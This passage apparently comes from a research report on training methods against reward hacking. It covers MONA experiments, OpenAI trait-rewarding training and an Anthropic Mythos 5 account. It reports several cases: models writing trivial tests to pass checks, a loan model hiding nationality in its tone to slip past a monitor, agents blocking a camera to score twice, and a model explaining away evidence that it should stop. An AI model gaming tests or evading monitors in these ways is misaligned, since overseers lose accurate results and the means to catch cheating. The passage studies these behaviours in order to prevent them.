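Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use a similar kind of approval to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training credits each step with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits a step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

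reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer has to make the estimate without seeing how the step turns out. This differs from the step-by-step rewards described earlier, which ordinary training still adds up over the whole episode.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 1 point for correct tests and up to 1 for a program that passes them. Thorough tests earn 1 and the program then passes half of them, for a total of 1.5. Trivial tests also earn 1 and the program passes them all, for a total of 2, so ordinary training favours the trivial tests. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn 1 for the first step, so training does not favour the trivial ones.

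Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards and wrote better programs, although the rewards for each step were the same under both methods.

In a second experiment, the model assessed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more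 negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor rarely penalised this. With MONA, nationality made no difference, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

In the third experiment, a small puzzle, an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that agents with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of episodes. Agents trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated, and they did the task properly in 99.9% of episodes.

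A realistic overseer would be imperfect. Heath trained one to predict which actions led to good behaviour and which to cheating. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the job in only 11.9% of episodes. This may be weak evidence about MONA, because this agent trained for about 1,500 steps and the original ones for about a million. In the original puzzle, adding errors to the overseer's estimates also made the agent less reliable. Letting the agent look a few steps ahead made up for this, but letting it look too far ahead made it cheat again.

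The overseer's approval must not depend on real results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the outcome as the approval, the hidden signals returned. This is a problem for methods that judge an action after its outcome is known, which worked well for the shopping assistant. Farquhar and colleagues argue that it is safer to rely on foresight for long plans and to deal with single misleading replies in other ways. MONA can't prevent such replies or stop a model from copying expected test answers into its code, because each takes only one step.

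MONA also gives up some performance, because a model doesn't learn good plans that its overseer can't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a program trained with MONA would have been unlikely to find it. In their experiments with flawed rewards, MONA improved the real results, so the loss should matter most where the reward is already accurate.

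They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. The Hugging Face break-in weakens both reasons, at least for agents with access to real computer systems.

### Rewarding the traits themselves

Most of these methods try to stop training from rewarding the wrong thing. Developers can also add training that rewards conduct they want in every situation, such as honesty. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, tested this with invented but realistic conversations. Each put the model in a situation where it might fail to show a good trait, such as openness to correction, fairness or concern for people's welfare. For example, a conversation might tempt the model to overstate a scientific conclusion. The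 researchers mixed a small amount of this material into otherwise normal reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training without it.

The model with the extra training did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks that it hadn't trained on, including ones on deception, reward hacking and medical advice. If the training had no effect and the benchmarks were independent, a result at least this good would occur less than once in a million tries. Many of the benchmarks measure similar things, so the true probability is higher, and the count doesn't show how large the improvements were.

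The gains also carried over between subjects, which looks like emergent misalignment in reverse. A model trained only on the health conversations improved on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health. Another model, trained without health or science conversations, improved on health questions graded against doctors' rubrics.

The improved behaviour was also harder to undo. Prompts that told the model to play a harmful character affected it less, while helpful instructions worked as well as before. After further training on bad medical advice, the model kept much more of its good behaviour outside medicine than a comparison model did. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the resistance may have come from ordinary reinforcement learning.

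Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 also suggests that this kind of training helps. The company had built a few environments in which an obstacle made the task impossible and the model earned reward only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake and doubts that they caused the laziness. Anthropic later took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of such environments. It then measured how readily the model explained away evidence that it should stop, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

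A model could produce many of these results by learning what graders like. Graders in medicine, law and programming all tend to reward honesty, so a model that had learned to please them would improve in every subject, including ones it hadn't trained on. Its resistance to harmful characters is weaker evidence of reward-seeking, but a model that recognised those prompts as a test might also resist them to please graders. None of OpenAI's comparisons described here can distinguish between the two explanations.

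Højmark and colleagues' method could test whether a trained model's traits, such as honesty, are its own or depend on what it believes graders reward. Researchers would teach one copy of the model that graders reward honesty and another that graders reward finishing the task at any cost. If the traits are the model's own, both copies should stay honest.
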